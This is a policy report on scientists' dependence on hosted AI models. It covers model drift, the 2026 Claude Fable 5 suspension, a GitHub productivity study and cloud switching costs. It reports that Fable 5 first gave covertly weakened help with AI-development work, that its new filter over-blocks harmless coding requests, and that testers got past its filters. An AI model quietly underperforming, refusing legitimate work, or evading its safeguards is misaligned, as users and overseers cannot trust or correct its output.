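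| Comparison of founders | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university against other university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female against male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name against white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university against US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university against US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

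In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names noticeably more money, but a year later the advantage was gone. The effects as a group changed more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), and several changed at least four times as much over the year as over the last five weeks. However, no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. Facchini also wrote the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, so the result needs independent replication.

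The cause is unknown, though the prompts were identical to the last character. OpenAI acknowledges that it adjusts its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it has not published a date for any change that would explain these results. The 2025 replies also included no record of which model produced them, so Facchini cannot rule out that a different model was running under the same name.

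On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the change in its changelog but not in the replies. The advantage for elite graduates was 0.41 with the older model in September and 0.61 with the newer one in October. A sociologist using the older name to classify interviews that month could have ended up with labels from both models and nothing marking where the first model's labels ended.

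Promised notice periods give limited protection. Mistral gave three months' notice for one of its models, although its policy says six. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 in three months, although its policy also says six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but the company gave no reason. Regulators who accept a year-old test of a model face the same problem as scientists, because the model may have since been changed or retired.

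### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 shows that a provider can also deliberately weaken a model without notifying the user. The 319-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, disclosed that Fable would give less effective help with building the most advanced language models, for example with the systems used to train them. Requests that triggered Fable's limits on cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, and the user saw a notice. But the limits on AI development "will not be visible to the user", according to the original wording quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*.

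According to technical details reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals while it worked, or retrain a small part of the model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A crop scientist would almost certainly never have encountered these limits, but a university group studying how to train language models might have encountered them often.

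Anthropic argued that its model could speed up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models. Researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes open-model developer Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling" and "anti-science". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that the restrictions would hinder academic research.

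Within a day of the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, the company's apps now send affected requests to the latest Opus model and tell the user. The API blocks affected requests and gives a reason, unless the developer has asked for an automatic switch to another model. The restriction remains, but scientists can now tell when it applies.

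If a university group had tested Fable 5 on writing training code on the day of its release, the hidden limits could have lowered the score, and the group could not have told this from the answers. It might then have published a false finding about what the model could do. With visible limits, the group can leave out the affected questions or report them separately, provided it saves the record that comes with each reply.

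The name Fable 5 also covered three different services in just over three weeks. The first had hidden limits, and the second had visible ones. The third began on 1 July, after the government-ordered withdrawal, when Anthropic restored the model with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, as Facchini notes. A paper that gives only the name "Claude Fable 5" does not identify which service produced its results.

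### Repeating an experiment with a hosted model

How much these changes matter depends on what the model does in a study. If a scientist uses a model to write an analysis program, other scientists can run the program without the model. If a model sorts 50,000 abstracts, the laboratory can publish the prompts and the sorted list so that others can check the labels. But once the provider retires the model, nobody can apply exactly the same method to the next year's abstracts. If the study is about the model, retiring it can make the finding impossible to check.

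Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users protested, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In late September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. When Wu wrote, OpenAI had not released a fixed copy of GPT-4o's later versions. A psychologist who studied conversations with those versions therefore cannot repeat the study with the same model.

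These cases are the main argument against closed models in research. A laboratory that runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes. Random sampling or different hardware may still cause slight variation in the answers, but the laboratory can record and control both. Renting the same model from a hosting company gives much less protection. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a team at the company QingCheng.AI concluded that each host in effect offers its own service, with reliability and length limits that differ between hosts and vary over time. Demirer and colleagues add that hosts may run a model at lower numerical precision, which can change its answers.

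The argument for closed models starts from their quality, because a weaker model that repeats its mistakes gives consistent results that are not very useful. Many scientific claims also do not depend on one particular model. Facchini found that models from five developers favoured graduates of elite universities in all 16 runs of the main test over 13 months. The finding still held after the models that first produced it were retired. For general claims like this, agreement among several current models is probably better evidence than an exact repeat with one old model.

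Claims about the size or form of an effect are much more fragile. In the same 16 runs, the advantage for elite graduates ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. DeepSeek's older model gave the elite founders it funded about €30,400 more than the other founders it funded, and the newer model reduced that difference to about €9,400. But the gap in how often the two groups received funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A researcher who repeated only the measurement of funding amounts would have wrongly concluded that the bias had shrunk.

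Closed models are a poor choice for work that must stay comparable over many years, such as a national database that a model labels each year. An open-weight model that the research system runs itself is probably better for this work, even if somewhat less accurate. The need to repeat a study gives scientists little reason to avoid hosted models for writing code or reading papers.

Scientists who use hosted models can limit the damage when a model is retired or changed. They can choose a model name with a date in it, and save every prompt and reply along with the model name that the provider returns. They can also keep a hand-labelled sample for testing new models. With 400 labelled abstracts, a laboratory could estimate a new model's accuracy to within about five percentage points, perhaps in an afternoon. The same sample makes it easier to change provider.

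These habits do not catch every change. Between September and October 2026, the advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while the model name in its replies stayed the same. Facchini ran the test only once in each month, so ordinary variation could explain part of the rise. Providers could solve more of the problem by letting researchers use retired models. Anthropic has promised to preserve its retired models' weights for as long as the company exists, but that promise does not include access for outside scientists.

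## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and how users responded

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5, its strongest public model, three days after launch. Customers had no warning, whereas providers usually announce a model's retirement weeks or months ahead. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Because the shutdown was imposed from outside the company and lasted 19 days, it shows how users respond when a leading hosted model disappears.

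### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer filters on cybersecurity requests, only to a small group of partners who look for software vulnerabilities to fix. A week earlier, President Trump had told federal agencies to set up a scheme for early government access to powerful new models. According to Fortune (2026), companies could volunteer to give that access for up to 30 days before a wide release. An administration official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the launch.

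Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's filters. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. At 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

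Willison (2026) ran a script that called Fable 5 repeatedly that evening, and it lost access at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. In India, the letter came at 2:51 on Saturday morning and access ended at 7:29, so a scientist there could have lost the model while asleep. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Opus 4.8, the next strongest.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all in the United States. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had no access in late June, according to Science|Business, a news service on research policy.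 The exemption did not help users of Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the licence rule for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. The company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so universities that buy AI through a cloud contract may have waited longer. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to pay for it separately.

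### The legal route

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export control system. Without public consultation, it can send a company a confidential "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

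The letter cited two provisions. The first covers exports that risk reaching the military intelligence services of listed countries, including China and Russia. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Yet the licence rule applied to foreign persons of every country, so Canadian researchers faced the same restriction as Russian intelligence officers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls a worldwide rule on these grounds unprecedented.

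The main legal dispute is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown reads as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks that power today.

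Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the best argument available to the government. Access may leak the technology itself, because a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because the same export regulations exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a single answer could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention their answers.

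The government's legal position therefore looks doubtful, but this was little help to users. Anthropic complied with the order within five hours. Members of Congress asked Lutnick about the new use of export law in a letter on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days into the shutdown, and Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. A laboratory abroad can lose weeks of work to an order that a court might later strike down.

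### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The order applied to people based on nationality and immigration status, wherever they were. It covered a French postdoctoral researcher in Boston but not an American on sabbatical in Paris who used a personal account. It also covered organisations incorporated outside the United States, so an Indian university counted as a foreign person even if the employee using the model was American.

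Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut the models down for all customers because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account shows an email address, a payment card and an approximate location, none of which proves citizenship. Even if Anthropic had blocked every connection from abroad that evening, it would have broken the order whenever a foreign student in California asked a question.

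Requests from programs are even harder to sort. Greenberg Traurig points out that a request may come from a company's internal tool, a sales platform or an autonomous agent, and that the person behind it may be a foreign employee or contractor of the customer. The customer would then also have to check who uses its software. A university that offers a writing assistant to 40,000 students through one API account would have to ask each student for a passport or switch the assistant to a different model.

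The breadth of the shutdown may have helped foreign scientists, because American companies also lost Fable 5 and had a reason to press for its return. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI centre at the Swiss university EPFL, expects US providers to eventually check their users much as banks do. He told Science|Business that most European scientists would pass, but that a laboratory could lose access because it had a Chinese graduate student or worked on a topic Washington disliked. With such checks, the US government could cut off foreigners with much less harm to its own economy.

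### The reasons on each side

The administration feared that attackers could use the bypass to reach abilities that Fable's filters were meant to block. An official told Axios that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its computer security, which might take a few weeks. Support for the order crossed party lines. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and agreed with the administration, according to the law firm Steptoe.

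Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, in which someone asked the model to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying that standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases, because none can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

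Anthropic later ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the report's one demonstration of an attack, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If these tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and it tested only those tasks. SiliconANGLE describes separate work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose testers spent two more days on a jailbreak and could sometimes get the model to produce several malicious steps in a row. It is unclear whether that finding influenced the order.

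The outcome of the dispute suggests that the danger was manageable. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained how the company would keep foreigners out, and the restored service was open to users worldwide. The government probably focused on foreigners more because it chose to use export law, which applies only to them, than because it had found that foreign users were the main risk.

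The settlement also had drawbacks for scientists. Anthropic says the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8. This affects computer security researchers most. Dozens of security leaders had already warned that the order could weaken American defences, and in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos says the order set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

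### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models but gave only a small group of partners access. OpenAI said it had shown the government the models beforehand and told officials who the partners were, and that officials had asked for the limited start. It planned a general release within weeks and objected to making this kind of government process permanent, saying it keeps the best tools from users, including partners abroad.

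OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had reportedly raised the national security concerns. The criteria for approval were unclear, so a foreign university could not have known whether to apply.

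A delayed launch does less damage to a research system abroad than a shutdown, since no laboratory has yet built anything on the new model. It is also easier for a government to arrange. The Commerce Department had to stretch export law to stop Anthropic and was sued within two weeks. OpenAI agreed to a request, so customers had no order to challenge in court.

From 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, most foreign laboratories could use neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model, so a second contract with OpenAI would not have replaced the access a ministry lost under its contract with Anthropic.

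### What programmers did without Fable 5

The best measurement of the effect on users comes from public GitHub records. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 over the same weeks and never used Fable 5. Hua identified the models from a line that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add to a piece of work to name the model that helped write it.

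Hua counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and checked whether someone accepted ("merged") each one within seven days. The statistical model was

merged = developer + day + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + error

The developer term accounts for differences in how often people's work gets merged, and the day term accounts for anything that affected everyone on a given date. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark work by the Fable users before the launch, during the first three days and in the two weeks after the model's return, with the suspension as the baseline. The effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃, which measures how much more often the users' work was accepted with the model than without it, after accounting for changes in the comparison group.

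The programmers switched quickly, mostly to Opus 4.8. In the first three days, 82.3% of the Fable users' labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming ability, Opus 4.8 solves 69.2% of the tasks and Fable 5 solves 80.0%. Yet the merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could easily be zero.

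| Effect of having Fable 5 | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days (main result) | +1.4 | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Merged within seven days, per pull request that used Fable 5 | +2.7 | −2.6 to +8.0 |
| All the programmers' pull requests, labelled or not | +0.5 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| All pull requests, each programmer counting equally | +3.6 | +0.1 to +7.1 |

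Only the last estimate is statistically significant, and it suggests that a typical programmer may have lost slightly more than the main result implies. The Fable users did not slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day each before the launch, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

Hua ran a similar comparison on five ordinary upgrades, in which 1,208 programmers chose to switch to a newer Claude model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. Hua attributes this to programmers mostly giving AI tools work that the older model could already do. That explanation fits the users' behaviour after Fable 5 came back, when only 26.9% of their labelled pull requests named it. The cap on weekly use also held that figure down.

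The study's most serious limit as evidence about dependence is that these programmers had used Fable 5 for only three days. They had no time to build software around it or adjust their habits, so the study measures the effect of losing a somewhat better model and almost none of the difficulty of switching. Programmers who had spent six months fitting their tools to Fable 5 could have fared much worse.

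The programmers could also switch to a similar model from the same company, in the same tool and with the same account. For programmers who lose one model, Hua's result therefore supports a daily loss closer to the $5 assumed earlier than to the $20, or even below $5. It is not an estimate of the loss from a ban on every American model.

Merging is a weak measure of quality here. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves without waiting for anyone else, and 90% had no approval from another account. Before the launch, 92.7% of the Fable users' pull requests were already merged within seven days, so the rate could rise by at most 7.3 points. A programmer who spent an extra hour correcting the weaker model's code would look the same in these records as one who did not.

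Most of the programmers' work carried no label. During the suspension, 6.7% of their pull requests had a line crediting Claude, so the 74.6% figure covers about 5% of all their pull requests. The rest could have come from a rival's model, from unlabelled use of Claude, or from people working alone. The records are therefore not enough to tell how many users left for OpenAI or Google. The merge estimate is more reliable because it changed little when Hua included the unlabelled work.

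### What scientists reported

Hua's programmers may not resemble scientists, and the strongest complaints came from mathematics. At the VivaTech conference in Paris on 18 June, France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, said colleagues in mathematics had told him the US restriction had cut them off from leading models and put their work at risk. He said it was the first time such a restriction had affected the field.

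The account is second-hand, and Science|Business reports no names, projects or number of people affected. The mathematicians had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and they could still use Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's public models. They probably lost work they had just begun or planned, and the expectation that the best model would stay available. Baptiste speaks for a government that wants Europe to rely less on American technology.

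Even so, hard proofs are among the tasks for which the strongest model matters most, while Hua's programmers probably gave their tools work that an older model could do. Hua's finding and the mathematicians' complaint can therefore both be true. Researchers could settle the matter by giving both models the same unsolved research problems and comparing how many each one advanced.

Coda Story reports that some mathematicians worry that if their field comes to rely on particular models, AI companies could, without any government order, limit access to a chosen few or charge more than most departments can pay. The Mythos exemption of 26 June, with its list of approved American organisations, came close to the first of these outcomes, though it resulted from an official decision about security.

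Researchers who spoke to Science|Business disagreed about how exposed science is. Bengüsu Özcan of the Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank, argues that good data often matter more than computing power. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, need far less computing to train than leading general models, and European supercomputers could handle them. But Özcan's report notes that newer "AI scientist" systems, which plan analyses and suggest hypotheses, are sometimes built on American models. Google's AI Co-Scientist, for example, runs on Gemini.

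Antoine Bosselut, who works on language processing at EPFL, saw little alternative to American models for such assistants. He thought Chinese models that run on local machines were generally weaker unless a laboratory built custom tools around them, which most scientists lack the time to do. Mattias Björnmalm, who heads the university association Cesaer, thought abandoning US models would be an overreaction, while Salathé urged every researcher to look for alternatives in advance. All three gave informed opinions after watching the shutdown for about two weeks, but none based them on a count of lost work.

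The damage to trust may last longer than the interruption in access did. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the restriction would put people off American companies and that Chinese suppliers would step in. At VivaTech, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared the ban to a ban on the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Governments also began revising their AI plans soon afterward.

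### Earlier withdrawals of digital services

*Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, described the shutdown as a further step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. Three earlier cases show how much it matters what kind of technology is involved and who gives the order.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the controls failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the code, and that the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners held a copy of Fable 5, so the 2026 order took effect within hours.

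Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks. Because the dispute concerned one country, OpenAI could block users by location without cutting off anyone else. Blocking by location could not satisfy the nationality rule of 2026. Kreitmeir and Raschky, whose study Hua cites, compared GitHub programmers in Italy with those in other European countries and found no change in the overall output of experienced programmers in Italy. That agrees with Hua's result, but ChatGPT was far weaker in 2023 and programmers had built much less around it.

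Microsoft's dispute with Nayara Energy is the closest parallel to the position of an Indian university. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, which does business throughout the EU, then suspended the refiner's email and other services, although India had not adopted the sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off.

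Nayara had a contract with Microsoft and could take its complaint to a court at home. Users of Fable 5 usually had no claim under their contracts, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, because the provider was obeying the law. The Nayara case also shows that an American provider may withdraw a service in India because of European rules. An Indian laboratory that uses a hosted model is exposed to the law of every place where its provider does too much business to risk breaking it.

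## Cloud market inquiries and the cost of moving research data

The order that removed Fable 5 in June 2026 covered two models and did not affect users' files. Many laboratories also keep their data with an American cloud company, and data are harder to move than prompts. A university with hundreds of terabytes of microscope images on Amazon's servers may stay with Amazon, and use the AI models Amazon sells, because moving the images costs too much. Competition authorities in Britain and the European Union have spent several years examining how strong this lock-in is.

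### How data gravity reaches AI models

The software engineer Dave McCrory coined the term data gravity in a 2010 blog post. He compared a large collection of data to a planet that pulls in nearby objects. Programs run faster near the data they read, so users place new programs there. Those programs produce more data, which attracts more programs.

In 2024 UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic records of half a million volunteers, began requiring most researchers to analyse its data on an online platform that runs on Amazon's cloud. A geneticist in Nairobi or Pune who wants to use an AI model on those records therefore needs one that the platform allows.

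Cloud companies also connect their own models directly to customers' storage. Google, for example, lets analysts call Gemini from inside BigQuery, its database service. Connecting an outside model takes new accounts, new permissions and sometimes a new data protection review. The volume of data is rarely an obstacle for text. A million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) take up about four megabytes, and sending them out of Amazon's cloud costs less than a twentieth of a cent. But an AI agent that read 60 terabytes of images a month from another company's cloud would incur about $5,000 in monthly egress fees, the charges for moving data out.

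Laboratories that fine-tune a closed model usually cannot move the tuned model to another provider, because downloading it would reveal the original provider's weights. They can only keep their training examples and use them to tune another model. A laboratory that tunes an open-weight model can normally copy the tuned weights and run them elsewhere.

Search tools can also tie a laboratory to a particular model, though less obviously. Tools that search a collection by meaning use a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding), with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. Each model assigns these numbers differently, so a question encoded by one model cannot be compared with passages encoded by another. A laboratory that changes models therefore has to encode its whole collection again. For a million papers of 10,000 tokens each, at an assumed price of 10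 cents per million tokens, this would cost only $1,000. Checking that the new index still finds the right papers would probably cost more.

### What the UK inquiry found

According to the 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, providers compete mainly for customers who are moving into the cloud for the first time. Economic models of switching costs predict this pattern.

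The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, then investigated in more depth and announced its decision in July 2025. It divided the market into infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) and platforms (ready-made services for building and running programs). The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025) gives each company's 2024 share of supply as a range, for the UK and the European Economic Area together.

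| Company | Infrastructure | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

The three American companies therefore supplied between 65% and 90% of infrastructure. Shares of past sales can mislead in a market that grows by nearly 30% a year, so the CMA also looked at data-centre capacity, new customers and where new revenue was going. These measures suggested that Microsoft and Amazon would remain the two leaders for years to come. Both had also earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. The House of Lords Library (2026) reports that the same three companies held almost two thirds of the worldwide market in 2025, and that the eight largest providers were all American or Chinese.

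Fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. A low switching rate alone is weak evidence of lock-in, but the CMA also found high profits and specific obstacles to switching, which makes its case stronger. Large customers more often use several clouds, but they still spend most of their money with one.

Egress fees most burden smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their spending. The fees also discourage rivals from competing for those customers. Technical differences between clouds make services hard to compare, replace or combine, and staff trained on one cloud cannot easily transfer their skills to another.

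The CMA cleared two other practices that critics had objected to. Under committed-spend agreements, customers promise to spend a certain amount in return for a discount. The CMA concluded that these agreements do not harm competition because rivals can profitably match the discounts. It reached a similar conclusion on cloud credits, the free allowances that providers give new customers, though it warned that larger credits could become harmful. These findings concern the market as a whole, and individual institutions can still face losses or higher bills. A university that has promised three years of spending loses money if it leaves after one, and a laboratory that built its systems on free credits faces the full price when they run out.

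Microsoft's software licences did more harm. Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for products such as Windows Server and the database SQL Server, which their customers run in the cloud. For some of these products, they can pay more than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. Customers who already own licences usually cannot use them on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

The CMA concluded that market concentration, barriers to switching and Microsoft's licensing each harmed competition. It calculated that UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year if prices were 5% above a competitive level. The 5% was an illustration, and the CMA did not estimate the actual overcharge.

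There was little evidence in 2025 that AI deepens this lock-in. AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, and buying access to a model led to little extra demand for other cloud services. The CMA expected both effects to grow. Its evidence dates from before AI agents became common in laboratories, so it is probably out of date on this point.

### What Amazon and Microsoft have changed

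The CMA panel that ran the investigation recommended that the regulator's board consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services. This legal designation would let the CMA set binding rules for each company. In March 2026 the board decided to accept voluntary changes instead. Its chair, Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, took no part in the decision. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies promised UK customers:

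- free data transfer for customers who leave, with at least 180 days to finish, up from 90 at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft;
- the same right for customers who give up only one service;
- transfers at cost for customers who use several clouds at once;
- direct links between the companies' data centres and those of Google.

The companies also agreed to write the fee promises into UK contracts. Microsoft's extra concessions mostly cover data held in its UK data centres, so they do little for a university in Lagos or Pune. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* quotes Microsoft as saying that it had already abolished fees worldwide for customers switching clouds, so customers in Britain mainly gain more time and the right to leave in stages.

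By October, AWS and Microsoft had dropped the fees they charged customers for leaving and begun linking their data centres to rivals', according to Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud switching* (2026). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now wants them to make it easier to manage logins and permissions across clouds, and to offer systems that can move between providers. In November it asked developers about these subjects, including Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs on many machines (EconoTimes, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use*, 2026). This suggests that it sees technical barriers as the larger remaining problem. It plans another update in spring 2027, and a full investigation of the cloud market is still possible (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*,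 2026).

Microsoft made no material progress on licensing, so the CMA opened a separate investigation into its business software. In October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in that area. *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of 13 February 2027 for the final decision. One question is whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. That choice may matter more than egress fees to universities that run on Word, Outlook and Teams, because it affects which AI assistant most of their staff see first.

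The British government is also trying to use its own buying power. Its National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, launched in December, will centralise £1 billion of purchases and aims to give British firms a better chance (Woollacott, 2026, *Government launches new cloud buying program*).

### The EU's switching rules

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers any cloud provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. Providers cannot require more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, but it can take up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can also extend the period once. The Act also requires providers to remove technical, contractual and organisational obstacles to switching.

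Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers who switch no more than the provider's own cost of the move, and from that date they may not charge for switching at all. The ban covers egress fees but not penalties for ending a contract early. A university that promised three years of spending could therefore move its data without a fee and still owe the penalty. Customers who use two clouds at the same time may still have to pay for transfers, at cost.

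In early December 2026, the at-cost stage had about five weeks left, and large providers had already changed their terms. Amazon published guides to exporting data from its main services and a register of the formats it uses. According to the CMA's *Appendix N*, IBM planned to charge EU customers at cost until January 2027 and nothing afterwards, but did not extend the at-cost rate to UK customers. Common technical standards were developing more slowly. In March, Amazon and Microsoft could promise UK customers only that they would extend EU standards to them once those standards existed. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* points out that several of the promises made in the UK repeat what EU law already required.

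In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt some customised services under older contracts from most of the switching rules, but to keep the limits on charges. It has also opened investigations into whether Amazon and Microsoft should face the stricter duties of "gatekeepers" in cloud services.

The EU Data Act helps less with moving AI models than with moving files. It entitles customers to export the data they put in and the data their use generates, but not the provider's trade secrets. A laboratory in Lyon should be able to retrieve its training examples and the model's answers, but the provider would probably keep the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. Laboratories outside Europe have no rights under the Act and depend on whatever terms a provider offers worldwide.

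### Moving one petabyte

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, which a large imaging or gene-sequencing centre can easily fill. Over a fully used line of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

8 × 10¹⁵ bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Few laboratories have such a line to themselves. At one gigabit per second, the same transfer takes 93 days, longer than the 60 days Microsoft allowed before it extended the period for UK customers. Finishing in 60 days requires a sustained speed of about 1.5 gigabits per second, and finishing in 180 days requires a third of that. For a university with a slow connection, the extra time could matter as much as the waived fee.

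In 2025 Amazon's list price for sending data from its US data centres to the internet was 9 cents per gigabyte for the first 10 terabytes each month, 8.5 cents for the next 40 terabytes, 7 cents for the next 100 terabytes and 5 cents after that. Sending a petabyte in one month would cost $900 + $3,400 + $7,000 + $42,500 = $53,800. Sending it from Mumbai, where the lowest rate was 8 cents, would cost about $80,000.

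Research institutions have several ways to pay less.

| Way of moving one petabyte out of Amazon's cloud | Egress fee |
|---|---|
| Over the internet from the United States | $53,800 |
| Over the internet from Mumbai | about $80,000 |
| Over a dedicated line, at 2 cents per gigabyte in the US or Europe | $20,000, plus rent for the line |
| Under the academic waiver | none, if spread over about 27 months |
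| Under the free programme for departing customers | none, if finished in time |

Amazon's academic waiver covers egress fees of up to 15% of a qualifying institution's monthly bill. Storing a petabyte costs about $21,500 a month at the standard rate, so the waiver is worth about $3,200 a month, enough to transfer out 37 terabytes. This is generous for a laboratory that shares files with collaborators, but it covers only a small part of the petabyte if the laboratory wants to change providers. A laboratory that stayed an extra year to use the waiver would pay far more in storage than it saved in fees.

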